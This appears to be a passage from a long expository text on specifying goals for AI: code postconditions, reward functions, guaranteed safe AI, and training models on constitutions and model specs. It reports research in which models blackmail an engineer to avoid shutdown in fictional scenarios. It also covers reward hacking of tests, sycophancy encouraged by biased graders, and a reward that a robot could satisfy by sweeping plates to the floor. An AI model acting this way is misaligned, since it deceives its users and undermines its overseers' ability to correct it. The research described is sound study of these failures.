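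In 2025 Wentworth and David Lorell published a theorem of this kind in *Natural Latents*. They consider two agents that make the same predictions but may explain them with different latent variables, and give conditions under which the first agent's variable must be a function of the second's. Roughly, the first agent's variable must account for all the connections between the parts of what the agents observe, and it must be possible to work out the variable when any one part is missing. The bias of a coin nearly meets both conditions over a thousand tosses. Given the bias, the tosses are independent, and leaving out one toss hardly changes the estimate of the bias. Any agent that predicts the tosses equally well must therefore have something that corresponds to the bias.

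This is progress on pointing an objective at trees and coins. But the theorem assumes that the two agents already make the same predictions, and a person who believes in ghosts makes different predictions from a machine that doesn't. It also isn't clear that happiness meets the theorem's conditions, since people who know someone equally well can disagree about whether she is happy.

Abram Demski, whose earlier posts gave the problem its name, doubts that a general method for matching up two models would be enough. In a reply to Wentworth, he argued that an AI should learn a person's beliefs as well as her values. If an AI believed the moon was made of blue cheese, its plans would worry her even if it had her utility function right. He wanted the AI to use the beliefs people would endorse on reflection, rather than copy their mistakes, and to learn how they would want it to handle things that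 turn out not to exist. In a follow-up post, also called *The Pointers Problem*, he adds that even a perfect model of a person would not remove the difficulty. A machine that used the model to search for the options she would rate highest could find options that only looked good to her.

People do lose things they believed in. If the widow stops believing in ghosts, she may decide that leaving flowers for her husband was pointless, or that she had been doing it for her own sake all along and wants to continue. Her old utility function doesn't determine which she will decide, and she may not know until it happens.

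## Translating natural language into checkable specifications

Most people who ask for software are in an easier position than the widow, because they can usually tell whether a result is right even if they can't define what they want. Intent formalization relies on this ability. A language model translates a person's request into formal specifications, the person corrects them, and other software checks the program against the corrected specifications. Lahiri expects this to matter more as AI systems write code faster than people can review it.

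### Two readings of "remove duplicates"

The shop in the catalogue example wanted one copy of each number. Suppose a teacher runs a game in which every pupil writes down a number, and a number counts only if nobody else wrote it. Like the shop, she asks for a program that removes duplicates. If the list is 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, the shop wants 1, 2, 3, 4 and the teacher wants 1, 3, 4.

Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?*, used this request as an example and printed two postconditions by GPT-4, one for each reading. A postcondition is a condition that must be true whenever the program finishes. The one for the teacher's reading was:

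`assert all(numbers.count(i) == 1 for i in return_list)`

This postcondition requires every number in the result to occur exactly once in the original list. It rejects the shop's answer because 2 occurs twice, so it separates the two readings. But it is too loose, because an empty list passes. GPT-4's postcondition for the shop was also too loose. It required only that the result contain as many different values as the original, so a program that returned the list unchanged would pass.

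Lahiri's version of the teacher's postcondition has a second line:

`assert all(x in result for x in numbers if numbers.count(x) == 1)`

Every number that occurs once must now appear in the result, so the empty list fails. The specification is meant to remove duplicates, but it still accepts 1, 1, 3, 4 because neither line limits how often a number may appear in the result. A third line, `assert len(result) == len(set(result))`, would rule that out. The result 4, 3, 1 would still pass, and only the teacher can say whether it should.

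### From single tests to complete descriptions

Postconditions are one of four kinds of specification that Lahiri distinguishes. They differ in how much they cover and how much work they take.

| Kind | For the teacher's request | What a machine does with it |
|---|---|---|
| test | 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 must give 1, 3, 4 | runs the program on that list |
| code contract | the assertions above | checks them whenever the program runs |
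| logical contract | a formula about every possible list | tries to prove that the program always satisfies it |
| domain-specific language | a complete description in a notation built for one kind of task | generates the program |

Anyone can read a test, but it covers only one input. A code contract applies to every input the program receives, but it catches an error only after it has happened. A proof covers all inputs before the program runs. To write proofs, programmers use languages such as Dafny, which include an automatic theorem prover, but they often have to supply intermediate steps before the prover succeeds.

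3DGen shows what the approach in the last row can achieve. Language models translate the prose standards for network protocols into a language called 3D, and a compiler turns the result into a parser, a program that reads incoming data and rejects anything in the wrong format. The compiler guarantees that the parser matches the 3D description. 3DGen has produced parsers for 20 standard formats.

Network formats suit this approach unusually well. Engineers write the standards so that strangers can build compatible machines, and a parser has little purpose beyond accepting what the standard allows. Even so, a mistake in the 3D description would produce a parser that provably matches the description but violates the standard.

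### A strong specification that an empty list satisfies

Only the user knows what she meant, so no machine can confirm that a specification is right. A second specification written for comparison would need checking too. Experts who read a specification can also misjudge it. Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, examined a collection of small programming tasks for which language models, including GPT-4, had written a Dafny program and its specification. The researchers who built the collection had kept only pairs where Dafny could prove that the program met the specification. Such a proof is weak evidence by itself that the specification is right, since every program meets a specification that just says "true". The researchers therefore read the specifications and rated each one wrong, weak or strong.

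One task was to find the elements that two arrays a and b share. GPT-4's specification required the result to contain no repeats and to satisfy

∀x (x ∈ result → (x ∈ a ∧ x ∈ b)).

The reviewers rated the specification strong. Lahiri tested it on the arrays 3, 4, 5, 6 and 5, 7, 4, 10, whose shared elements are 4 and 5. The specification accepted the right answer. His software then altered that answer in five ways, and the specification should have rejected all five. It accepted two of them, one containing only 4 and the other only 5, so it scored 3/5, or 0.6.

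An empty result passes as well, for the same reason that the empty perfectoid space satisfied every condition about its points. The formula says that everything in the result is shared, but not that everything shared is in the result. Replacing "implies" with "if and only if" repairs it:

∀x (x ∈ result ↔ (x ∈ a ∧ x ∈ b)).

The reviewers may have missed this because "find the shared elements" means all of them in English, and a reader who already knows the task can read "all" into the formula.

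Lahiri found at least two more specifications that were too loose, though reviewers had rated them strong. One task was to find the largest difference between any two numbers in a list. The specification required only that no difference exceed the result, so for the list 2, 9 it would accept 100 as well as the correct answer, 7. In most other cases his scores agreed with the reviewers' ratings. His software could handle only 64 of the 153 specifications at the time, partly because some used definitions that the prover couldn't unfold far enough.

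Tests can check a specification only if the tests are right. Three specifications failed because the researchers had made mistakes when they copied the expected answers, such as giving the cube of 5 as 25 instead of 125.

Lahiri calls a specification "sound" if it isn't too strict and "complete" if it isn't too loose. Other researchers use the two words the other way round, so a specification called sound in one paper may be called unsound in another.

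### Asking people about examples

A user who can't read Dafny can still answer questions about particular inputs. TiCoder, a system by Lahiri and others, relies on this. It has a language model write several candidate programs and tests, then asks the user whether a test is right. If she says yes, it discards the programs that fail the test, and if she says no, it discards those that pass.

A test on which all the candidate programs agree wastes the user's time. TiCoder therefore scores each test by counting the programs that pass and the programs that fail, then dividing the smaller count by the larger. With five candidates, a test that two pass and three fail scores 0.67, while one that all five pass scores 0. For the shared-elements task, TiCoder might prompt the user to say whether 1, 2, 2 and 2, 2, 3 should give 2, 2. If she says no, she rules out repeated elements in the output, a detail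 she probably never thought to mention.

*LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 15 programmers. Lahiri describes them as professional developers, but the study lists nine as academics. Each participant did three tasks, each with a different assistant. Each task had five programs, four faulty and one correct, and the participant had to say which, if any, was correct.

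| Assistant | Correct judgements | Mental effort reported (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| shows all five programs | 40% | 45 |
| first asks whether two tests are right | 84% | 28 |
| first asks for the right output of two tests | 64% | 30 |

The improvement from 40 to 84 percent is statistically significant, but the one from 40 to 64 percent isn't. The participants who used the second assistant also had fewer programs to choose from, because the experimenters had picked tests that eliminated at least one program. TiCoder is meant to help by eliminating programs this way, but in real use the tests may not eliminate any, or all the candidates may be wrong.

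One task shows why supplying an answer can be harder than approving one. The program had to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. Everyone who saw the claim that 1, 2, 4, 6 gives 0 agreed with it. When the assistant asked for the output instead, half the participants answered 3, presumably because they looked for a gap inside the list. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that people might also have approved 3 if the assistant had suggested it. A wrong answer makes TiCoder discard every correct program.

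A larger experiment replaced the programmers with a simulated user whose answers came from the correct program. Within five questions, the share of tasks on which the system's first choice was correct rose by about 46 percentage points. Unlike the 15 programmers, the simulated user never made a mistake and had a definite answer for every input.

### Finding bugs in real programs

Generated specifications can also be useful without anyone answering questions, if they reveal that a program conflicts with its own documentation. Endres and colleagues tested this on 525 historical bugs in large Java projects. They gave GPT-4 and the open model StarChat the comments describing each faulty method, with or without the method's code, and asked for ten postconditions each time. A postcondition counted as catching a bug if the repaired program satisfied it in every test and the faulty program violated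 it in at least one.

In one project, a method was intended, according to its comment, to break text into lines no longer than a given width. But it added spaces at the start of some lines, which made them too long. GPT-4 turned the comment into an assertion that no line exceeds the width, and the faulty code failed that check.

Across both models and both kinds of prompt, the postconditions caught 64 bugs, or about one in eight. The best single combination, GPT-4 with the code included, caught 47, or 9 percent. Daikon, an older tool that infers specifications from program runs, did much worse on the bugs that Endres and colleagues tried it on. This is as expected, since specifications inferred only from a faulty program's behaviour will tend to include the fault as if it were intended.

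A developer hunting for an unknown bug would have a harder time than these numbers suggest, because the experimenters discarded wrong postconditions using the repaired program, which she doesn't have yet. With GPT-4's better prompt, a single postcondition had only a 39 percent chance of passing all the tests on the repaired program. So when an assertion fails, she has to work out whether the program or the assertion is wrong.

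Some false alarms come from missing assumptions about the input. In *Beyond Postconditions*, Richter and Wehrheim (2025) describe a function that finds the largest prime factor of n, written for values of n that are greater than 1 and not prime. A verifier that had only a generated postcondition reported a bug for n = 1, which the function was never meant to handle. Richter and Wehrheim therefore asked models for contracts, which add a precondition and require the output to meet the postcondition whenever the input meets the precondition.

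This reduced false alarms, but a precondition can also exclude too many inputs. A contract for the prime-factor function that applied only to n = 15 would hardly ever raise a false alarm, but it would miss nearly every bug. So Richter and Wehrheim also tested contracts against faulty programs that ChatGPT had written from the same task descriptions.

*Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (Yihan Dai and colleagues, October 2026) reports that only 39.5 percent of the GPT-5 contracts that raised no false alarms on the correct program rejected every faulty variant. This is a demanding standard, since a contract that rejects nine out of ten faulty variants fails it. The result is still sobering, because the tasks were short, self-contained functions in Python, a language that models know very well.

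### Agreement between two languages

If the user isn't available, one could ask a model for many specifications and choose the most common one. Dai and colleagues show how this goes wrong on the task HumanEval/135. A program receives a list of numbers and must return the last position, counting from 0, where a number is smaller than the one before it, or −1 if there is no such position. For the list 6, 0, 1, 2, 3, the answer is 1, because the only drop is from 6 to 0.

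Let D(i) mean that the list falls at position i, and let L(r) mean that it doesn't fall anywhere after r. A correct specification of the result r is

(r = −1 ∧ ¬∃i D(i)) ∨ (D(r) ∧ L(r)).

In 30 attempts, the model Qwen3.6-Flash produced a correct specification five times. It produced this one, or something equivalent, eight times:

r = −1 ∨ (D(r) ∧ L(r)).

The second formula accepts every right answer but also accepts −1 for every list. A program that searches backwards and stops one position too soon wrongly returns −1 for 6, 0, 1, 2, 3, and the formula accepts that result. Voting would select this formula, because the model repeats this mistake more often than it writes a correct formula.

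Dai and colleagues try to prevent the same mistake from appearing in both versions by having the model write the specification in two small, purpose-built languages. They accept it only if a solver proves that a version in one language is equivalent to a version in the other. Both languages can express the same first attempts at a specification, but they divide them up differently. For the sentence "if it rains, the match is off", one language might use two symbols, one for "if it rains, then …" and one for "the match is off". The other might use three, for "if … then …", "it rains" and "the match is off". The model therefore can't translate between them by swapping symbols, and has to work out the sentence again.

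The software builds both languages from fragments of ten first attempts, and even wrong attempts can contribute useful fragments. In HumanEval/135, these fragments helped the model write specifications in both languages that allow an output of −1 only when no element of the list is smaller than the one before it.

The table gives the percentage of accepted specifications that were neither too loose nor too strict, as far as the tests could show. HumanEval+ contains short functions, and LiveCodeBench contains harder competition problems.

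| Model | HumanEval+, voting | HumanEval+, two languages | LiveCodeBench, voting | LiveCodeBench, two languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 36 | 44 | 26 | 50 |
| Qwen3.6-Flash without reasoning | 59 | 68 | 44 | 56 |
| Qwen3.6-Flash with reasoning | 63 | 69 | 58 | 64 |

On LiveCodeBench, the method improved on voting by a relative average of 42.9 percent. Most of that gain came from GPT-5.4 mini, whose rate nearly doubled, while the better reasoner improved by only a tenth. On HumanEval+, the method improved on its best rival by 12 percent. For Qwen with reasoning, translating each specification into English and back into logic did slightly better, at 71 percent.

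The method accepted a specification for only 30 percent of the HumanEval+ tasks and 9 percent of the LiveCodeBench tasks, compared with 73 and 49 percent for voting. These low rates are partly justified, because the first attempts contained a correct specification for only 39 and 13 percent of the tasks, so voting must have accepted wrong ones for many of the rest. A developer would probably rather be told that a task is unresolved than rely on a bad specification, but this method would leave most tasks unresolved.

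Using two languages made matching errors somewhat less common. On HumanEval+, when two specifications were both wrong, they were wrong in the same way 25 percent of the time if they were in the same language and 22 percent if they were in different languages. On LiveCodeBench, the rate fell from 10 to 6 percent. Because the same model writes both specifications from the same first attempts, some shared mistakes are bound to survive. The models were small, and stronger ones might write better specifications in any language.

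An equivalence proof also can't show whether a program fits the shop's request or the teacher's. If the model interprets "remove duplicates" as keeping one copy and correctly encodes that meaning in both languages, the solver will prove the two versions equivalent, even though the program is wrong for the teacher.

Disagreement between specifications can at least reveal an ambiguity in the request. The task in HumanEval/154 is to check whether a word, or any rotation of it, occurs inside another word, but the description doesn't say what to do if the word being searched for is empty. When Qwen wrote ordinary specifications, 13 of the 22 valid ones belonged to a group that returned "true" for the empty word and only two to the group that returned "false", so a vote would have hidden the ambiguity. In one of the two special languages, however, eight of the ten specifications returned "false",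 while in the other all ten returned "true". The results were largely consistent within each language, and the conflict between the languages exposed the gap in the request, though someone would still have to ask the user how to fill it. Dai and colleagues found this case by looking through the results by hand, so it is an encouraging example rather than a measure of how well the method detects such gaps.

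### Goals for robots

A programmer can test a list function on thousands of inputs in a second, but collecting right and wrong examples of how a robot behaves in a flat or a factory is harder. Language models now also translate goals for robot behaviour into reward functions and temporal logic.

Eureka, which Yecheng Jason Ma and colleagues published in 2023, is the best-known early system for turning task descriptions into reward functions. It gave GPT-4 a description of a task and the source code of a simulator, and GPT-4 wrote a batch of reward functions as Python programs. Eureka then trained a simulated robot with each function, reported the results to GPT-4, and prompted it to improve the best one. The final reward functions outperformed ones written by human experts on 83 percent of the 29 tasks tested.

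Eureka chose the best reward using a formal objective, a measure of success that people had already written for each task. GPT-4 found rewards that made this objective easier to learn, for example by giving a robot hand credit for each small movement in the right direction. This is valuable, but people must first define success formally.

LEARN-Opt, a successor from 2025, removes this requirement by having language models also derive the measures of success from the written description. It reports results comparable to Eureka's, although the average reward function it generated failed, and finding good ones took repeated runs. Choosing the measure automatically brings back the problem with the shared elements. If a model measures "clear the table" by the number of objects left on the table, a robot that sweeps the plates onto the floor gets a perfect score. The system would then select reward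 functions that do well on this faulty measure.

In *Towards an Agentic LLM-based Approach to Requirement Formalization from Unstructured Specifications*, Tagliaferro, Guindani and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 3.1 Pro to produce temporal logic queries from three descriptions of people working with robots, including one about delivering coffee. Gemini extracted individual requirements from the prose, judged which of them the formal model of the scene could express, and translated those into queries. A typical query is for the probability that something happens within a time limit, such as the robot reaching the customer within two minutes.

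| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
| extracting requirements | 81.8% matched a human-written requirement, fully or partly |
| judging which ones a machine could verify | 88.7% correct |
| translating them into queries | 95.8% had valid syntax and 77.8% had the right meaning |

Nearly all the queries were well formed, but more than a fifth had the wrong meaning. Tagliaferro and colleagues used a second language model to judge whether the extracted requirements matched. They tested each stage on a correct version of the previous stage's output, but in real use, a requirement that the first stage missed would never reach the other two.

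Of the 71 requirements that people had written for the three scenes, only 52 were verifiable. Some of the others described design choices, and some concerned things that the formal model didn't represent. The model couldn't detect physical damage, for example, so a requirement that the robot must not break anything would have had no corresponding symbol. *Supporting Software Formal Verification with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a different obstacle. A verification team had to skip some requirements because linear temporal logic couldn't express them. A proof that a robot meets all its formal requirements doesn't show that it meets the requirements left out at this stage.

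### Guaranteed safe AI

The most ambitious plan for such specifications would apply them to powerful AI systems. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, who include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, propose that developers of critical systems should provide three things:

1. a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world;
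2. a safety specification, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable;
3. a verifier, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or a bound on the probability that it doesn't.

The argument has the same form as the one about the park barrier, with the world model replacing the domain assumptions. Suppose an AI system decides when to charge and discharge the batteries on a power grid. The world model describes the physics of the grid and gives a range for how fast demand can change. The safety specification requires the grid's frequency to stay within half a hertz of its target. The verifier must show that no permitted decision takes the frequency outside these limits, as long as demand changes at a rate within the assumed range. It doesn't need to analyze how the AI makes its decisions.

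Dalrymple took the idea to ARIA, a British government agency that funds high-risk research. In 2024 ARIA launched a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. The original plan was to develop languages for writing world models and specifications, train AI systems to help people write them and find the proofs, and test the results in areas such as energy networks.

Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong in August 2024, that engineers can prove things only about approximations of the world. Proofs are about symbols, and no complete set of symbolic rules exists for biology, chemistry or even most practical physics. In his view, the approximations are worst for the dangers people worry about most. Proving that a machine for making DNA will never produce anything harmful would require a model of what any possible sequence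 does in a human body. Even with perfect rules, nobody could measure the starting conditions precisely enough to apply them. Dickson also doubted that advanced AI would solve these problems in time, since the guarantees have to be ready before the dangerous systems are.

Supporters can accept the first point, because their proposal promises a guarantee only relative to a world model. The model can give a range of outcomes wide enough to contain the truth instead of an exact prediction, much as an engineer designs a bridge for more traffic than it is expected to carry. This answer works well for the power grid, where decades of measurements show how fast demand changes, but less well for a chatbot that talks to millions of people, because nobody knows the range of things those people might do afterward.

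A second reply is that a safety specification can be too strict on purpose. The DNA machine could refuse every sequence that isn't on a list of ones known to be harmless. Proving that it follows the list takes no biology. But biologists still have to decide what goes on the list, and the machine's safety depends on their judgement rather than on the proof. The list would also block new vaccines until someone had checked them, so the machine's operators would be under pressure to lengthen the list.

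Dickson's objections mostly concern the world model, but the safety specification also has problems. The frequency limit in the power-grid example leaves out the priorities most people would want in a shortage, so the AI could keep the frequency steady by cutting off a hospital before a car park. Someone looking at a simulation of that shortage would notice the mistake at once, just as the programmers in the TiCoder study could judge a test they hadn't thought of. A few such checks may be enough for a list function, but a grid has far more possible situations than anyone could look at, and the software choosing which ones to show would have to guess what people might object to.

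## Objectives written in natural language

An engineer who reads "in a shortage, put people's safety first" would know to cut off the car park before the hospital, and would probably spare the water pumps too, though the sentence mentions none of them. AI developers now use prose like this to describe much of what they want from their models. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the character and values the company wants its Claude models to have. OpenAI's counterpart, the Model Spec, is closer to a rulebook. Xie, Pawagi and colleagues extracted 405 rules from it in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (2026). Each section of the Model Spec has one of five levels of authority, and rules at a higher level override those at a lower one.

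Claude doesn't need to be given the text of its constitution in each conversation. *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026) recounts that Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to recite a long document about its values in late 2025. The document wasn't in the system prompt, the instructions a developer places before a conversation. Anthropic confirmed that it had used the document in training, and in January 2026 it published the full constitution, which is more than 35,000 tokens long.

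### How the text gets into the model

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, describe three stages in which Anthropic trains models to follow the constitution:

1. A language model writes many documents about the constitution, along with stories about AI systems that behave well. The developers train the new model to predict this text.
2. A language model drafts answers to difficult questions and rewrites them with the relevant part of the constitution in view. The developers train the new model to give the rewritten answers when it sees only the questions.
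3. The new model responds to a wide range of prompts and receives a score for each response. A learning algorithm then makes high-scoring responses more likely.

*Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that Anthropic also uses the constitution to rank responses. OpenAI has described a similar method for its safety rules, in which a grader model is given the relevant rules when it scores an answer.

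So people and language models read the text as prose when they write examples or grade answers, but the training itself runs on numbers. In the first two stages, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and training reduces the sum

L = −Σ log p(wₜ | w₁ … wₜ₋₁),

where wₜ is the token at position t of the example. This makes the model better at producing text like the examples. The developers hope that it picks up the values behind them as well.

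In the third stage, the signal is the score. One common algorithm, GRPO, has the model answer the same prompt several times. If answer i gets the score rᵢ, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ,

where r̄ is the average score for that prompt and σ is the standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose a user asks for an honest opinion of a poem, and the grader is biased toward warm answers. Three answers praise the poem and score 1, while a fourth points out that it doesn't scan and scores 0. The advantages are 0.58 for each of the first three and −1.73 for the fourth, so training discourages the honest answer. Even if the constitution were clear about honesty, this would still happen until somebody corrected the grader.

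The scores for many tasks don't depend on the constitution. Programming tasks, for example, can be scored by automatic tests, which models can learn to game. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that their methods don't replace good reinforcement learning, and that developers still need a way to make the rewards consistent with the constitution.

### Rules that come with reasons

In *Claude's new constitution*, the post introducing the constitution, Anthropic wrote that it expected a thorough explanation of its reasons to make training more likely to produce good values. The constitution discusses a rule that Claude should always recommend professional help when somebody raises an emotional topic. Anthropic worried that a model trained to follow this rule even when doing so didn't help the person might generalize, and come to care more about covering itself than about the people it talks to.

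Suppose a woman writes that she has just left her therapist's office and wants help wording an apology to her sister. Under the rule alone, Claude should advise her to see a therapist. A reader who knows the rule exists for her benefit would help with the apology.

A Model Spec rule that Xie and colleagues quote is closer to a bare instruction. When a user asks the assistant to transform a text, it should change only what the user asked it to change. If a user wants a translation of a letter dated 30 February, a model following the rule would leave the date alone. If it were also given the rule's purpose, which is to let users control their own text, it might leave the date and mention the problem. But the two documents differ only in degree. Anthropic's includes some absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping with biological weapons, and OpenAI's illustrates many of its rules with examples.

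Kutasov and colleagues have the best evidence that reasons help a model generalise. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 in three kinds of fictional scenario where an AI can protect itself or its goal by doing something unethical, such as blackmailing an engineer who is about to shut it down. The model misbehaved in 22 percent of cases, averaged over the three kinds. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in similar scenarios reduced the rate only to 15 percent.

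Next, they generated new examples with extra instructions that encouraged the assistant to think about its ethics, and deleted those instructions before training. The assistant still behaved well in every example, but now it usually explained why. The best version of this training reduced the rate to about 3 percent.

A smaller set of conversations, in which the assistant advised users who faced ethical dilemmas of their own, reduced the rate to about 1 percent. Without the step in which a model rewrote each answer to fit the constitution, the rate was 19 percent. The constitution evidently made a large difference through the examples it helped to shape.

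The answers with reasons may also have been better in other ways, since some of the extra instructions called for honesty and deference to people. The reasons were in the example answers, so the experiment doesn't compare a constitution that explains its rules with one that doesn't.

In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, on three constitutions with the same five rules. In the first, the rule about harm was only that "ChatGPT does not help anyone cause serious harm". The second added that the rules were binding because the constitution assigned them. The third justified the rule by saying that America's lead in AI depends on the world trusting American systems. Which version a model was trained on made little difference to its honesty, its misbehaviour in tests, or how well it resisted later training that rewarded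 breaking the rules.

This is a small negative result, with one model and one run of the initial training per constitution. The reason given for the rule was also strange. Hardly anyone would tell a new pharmacist that the reason not to help poisoners is the damage to exports, and a reason that mentioned the victims might have worked better. Khursheed and colleagues themselves cite an earlier experiment by Li and colleagues, in which explaining the values behind rules made models less likely to reinterpret the rules to suit themselves. The evidence therefore fairly strongly supports training on examples of good reasoning, but it is mixed on explaining rules in the constitution itself.

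### When readers disagree

Training on a text gives a muddled signal if its readers interpret it differently. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) put GPT-4 in charge of an imaginary lift and gave it Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. The first law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. During a lockdown for a deadly virus, a couple got in and insisted on going to the lobby. GPT-4 decided to lock them in the lift. Opening the doors could expose the couple to the virus, but confining them was also a harm, and the law has no rule for comparing the two.

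He and colleagues then took 56 principles from an earlier version of Claude's constitution and had five open models judge whether answers in 1,000 real chatbot conversations complied with each. For 20 of the principles, at least one judge disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For the requirement to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", the figure was over 85 percent. This is understandable because most people ask chatbots for things like spreadsheet formulas, and it isn't clear what an answer to such a request should indicate about humanity.

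Courts have conventions for reading unclear statutes, and He and colleagues gave the judges similar instructions, such as to read a rule narrowly by its wording or broadly by its purpose. On the five most disputed rules, the judges usually agreed more when they all had the same instruction, though some instructions increased agreement on only some of the rules.

The researchers also tried rewording rules automatically. They had one model read each rule in 12 different ways and measured the disagreement by the entropy

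H = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y),

where p(y) is the share of readings that lead to verdict y. If all 12 readings give the same verdict, H is 0. If one differs, H is 0.41, and an even split gives 1. A rule that an answer "must discourage and oppose torture" and other cruelty had an average entropy of 0.265. When the software changed this to "must not promote or condone", the average fell to 0.027.

A recipe for lentil soup shows why the change probably helped. The recipe does nothing to discourage torture, so a literal reader would say it breaks the first rule, but it obviously complies with the second. The second rule is also weaker, because a neutral description of medieval torture would satisfy it without opposing torture. Most of the seven people who compared the old and new wordings saw no substantial change in meaning. Still, He and colleagues acknowledge that their method makes judgements more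 consistent but doesn't guarantee that those judgements match what the rule's author intended.

Stronger models given a more detailed text also disagree. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) gave three grader models the whole Model Spec and asked whether 5,000 answers complied with it. Claude 4 Sonnet found problems with 48 percent of the answers, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each found problems with about 36 percent. Their overall agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.42, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

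In one case, a parent wanted a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change. o3 accepted the answer because it contained no false statements, but Claude 4 Sonnet marked it as breaking the requirement to be factual because it left out two well-established theories. People could easily disagree about this in the same way.

The choice of grader therefore affects any claim about how well a model follows its specification. In *BMMS*, Rhodes and Singer (2026), who work for a company that sells AI products, scored eight models on rules from published documents, including the Model Spec and Claude's constitution. When two more graders rescored the same answers, the order of the models stayed the same, but one model's score varied by as much as 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1. The order is more trustworthy than the scores, but it may partly reflect the scoring method, which leaves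 out answers that the grader considers not applicable. A model can therefore score better by declining to engage.

### When the rules conflict

Even if every reader understood each rule the same way, two rules could conflict. Zhang and colleagues looked for such conflicts by generating requests that set two values against each other. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values, such as "diplomatic cooperation", that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. Language models turned these pairs into more than 410,000 requests. In one, a user about to address a board wants a paragraph, without caveats, promising that a move to cloud computing will "definitely" halve the company's IT costs.

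Twelve models from four companies answered the requests. A classifier scored each answer from 0 to 6 on how strongly it favoured each of the two values. Zhang and colleagues calculated the standard deviation of the models' scores for each value and used the larger one as their measure of disagreement. In a varied subset of 300,000 requests, more than 70,000 produced substantial disagreement among most of the models.

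The researchers then used a majority vote of the three graders to judge whether the answers of five OpenAI models complied with the Model Spec. All five failed on 0.7 percent of the requests where their answers were most alike, but on 9.7 percent of those where their answers differed most. If five very different answers all fail, perhaps no answer could pass. For example, a user may ask for risky information that could have a legitimate use in research. Answering may break a safety rule, and refusing may break the rule to assume good intentions.

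These requests were meant to be difficult, so the percentages don't indicate how often conflicts occur in ordinary use. Under the grader vote, answers whose compliance was ambiguous also counted as failures. Xie and colleagues add that models may disagree because of differences in training or ability rather than a defect in the text. Conversely, if the models all resolve a contradiction the same way, their answers won't reveal it.

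Xie and colleagues therefore searched the text itself. Each of their 405 rules has a condition P under which it applies and a requirement Q. Two rules at the same level of authority are inconsistent if there is a situation s such that

P₁(s) ∧ P₂(s) ∧ no answer in s satisfies both Q₁ and Q₂.

A language model searched groups of related rules for such situations, taking into account the examples and exceptions elsewhere in the document. It reported 13 inconsistencies, and the researchers confirmed five. OpenAI's developers responded positively to the findings.

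In the main example, a user asks a model to add explanatory comments to some code and return only code. The code contains a syntax error. If the model fixes the error, it makes a change the user didn't ask for. If it leaves the error, the code won't run, and another rule requires that code "should typically be executable". This may not be a contradiction, since "typically" allows exceptions. A sensible programmer might leave the error and point it out in a comment.

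The word "typically" also helps to explain why Xie and colleagues kept the rules in English. They argue that formal languages flatten distinctions such as those between "may", "should" and "must". This is too sweeping, because logicians have long had operators for obligation and permission. But "typically" is harder to translate, since somebody would have to decide what the exceptions are.

Developers can also reduce the gap between a text and a model's behaviour by changing the text. *Self-CTRL* (2026) compares training a model's behaviour to fit its stated rules, training the stated rules to fit the behaviour, and doing both at once. All three methods increased agreement between the rules and the behaviour, even for principles kept out of training. Fitting the rules to the behaviour helps developers accurately describe what a model does, but it does not help someone whose rules already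 describe what they want.

### Dijkstra against Grove

Sean Grove, who worked at OpenAI, argued in his 2025 talk "The New Code" that people should treat the written specification as the valuable part of software. Programmers who describe what they want to a language model often keep the code and throw away the description. Grove compared this to shredding the source code and carefully storing the machine code. He called code a "lossy projection" of the specification, because even someone reading good code has to work out what its programmers were trying to achieve.

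The function that multiplies by 1.2 supports him, since nobody can tell from the code whether it adds a tax or a safety factor. But turning a description into code also adds information. Code for "remove duplicates" has to implement one of the two readings, and the person may discover which they wanted only when they see the result. If they throw away the code and keep the description, that decision is lost.

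Besides praising formal symbols, Dijkstra argued that vague instructions in natural language would make more work for both the person and the machine. Some people hoped that programming in English would shift work from programmers to machines. Dijkstra replied that the total amount of work isn't fixed, because both sides also have to work at communicating. He guessed that if people had only ever been able to instruct computers in their native languages, they might need thousands of years to develop a language narrow enough to use well.

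He was too pessimistic about what machines would be able to do with English, since chatbots can now write small programs from requests in English. But he was right that people would want something narrower. The Model Spec adds levels of authority and labels many of its rules with short codes. According to Grove, the codes link rules to difficult prompts that test whether a model follows them. Xie and colleagues found 279 of these labels and added 126 more to cover the remaining rules. The Model Spec partly formalizes how its rules relate to one another, but leaves most of what they require in English.

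Grove best shows what a specification is for with an example from April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model flatter its users. The Model Spec already prohibited sycophancy, so people could call the flattery a bug instead of wondering whether OpenAI had intended it. In Turner's terms, the document had jurisdiction over the model. Anthropic similarly calls its constitution the "final authority" on its vision for Claude and aims to make the rest of Claude's training consistent with that document. Prose can have this role without being very precise, provided the failure is as obvious as the flattery was. It is less useful when the graders disagree, as they did over the home-school curriculum.

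### Would an intelligent machine misread its goal?

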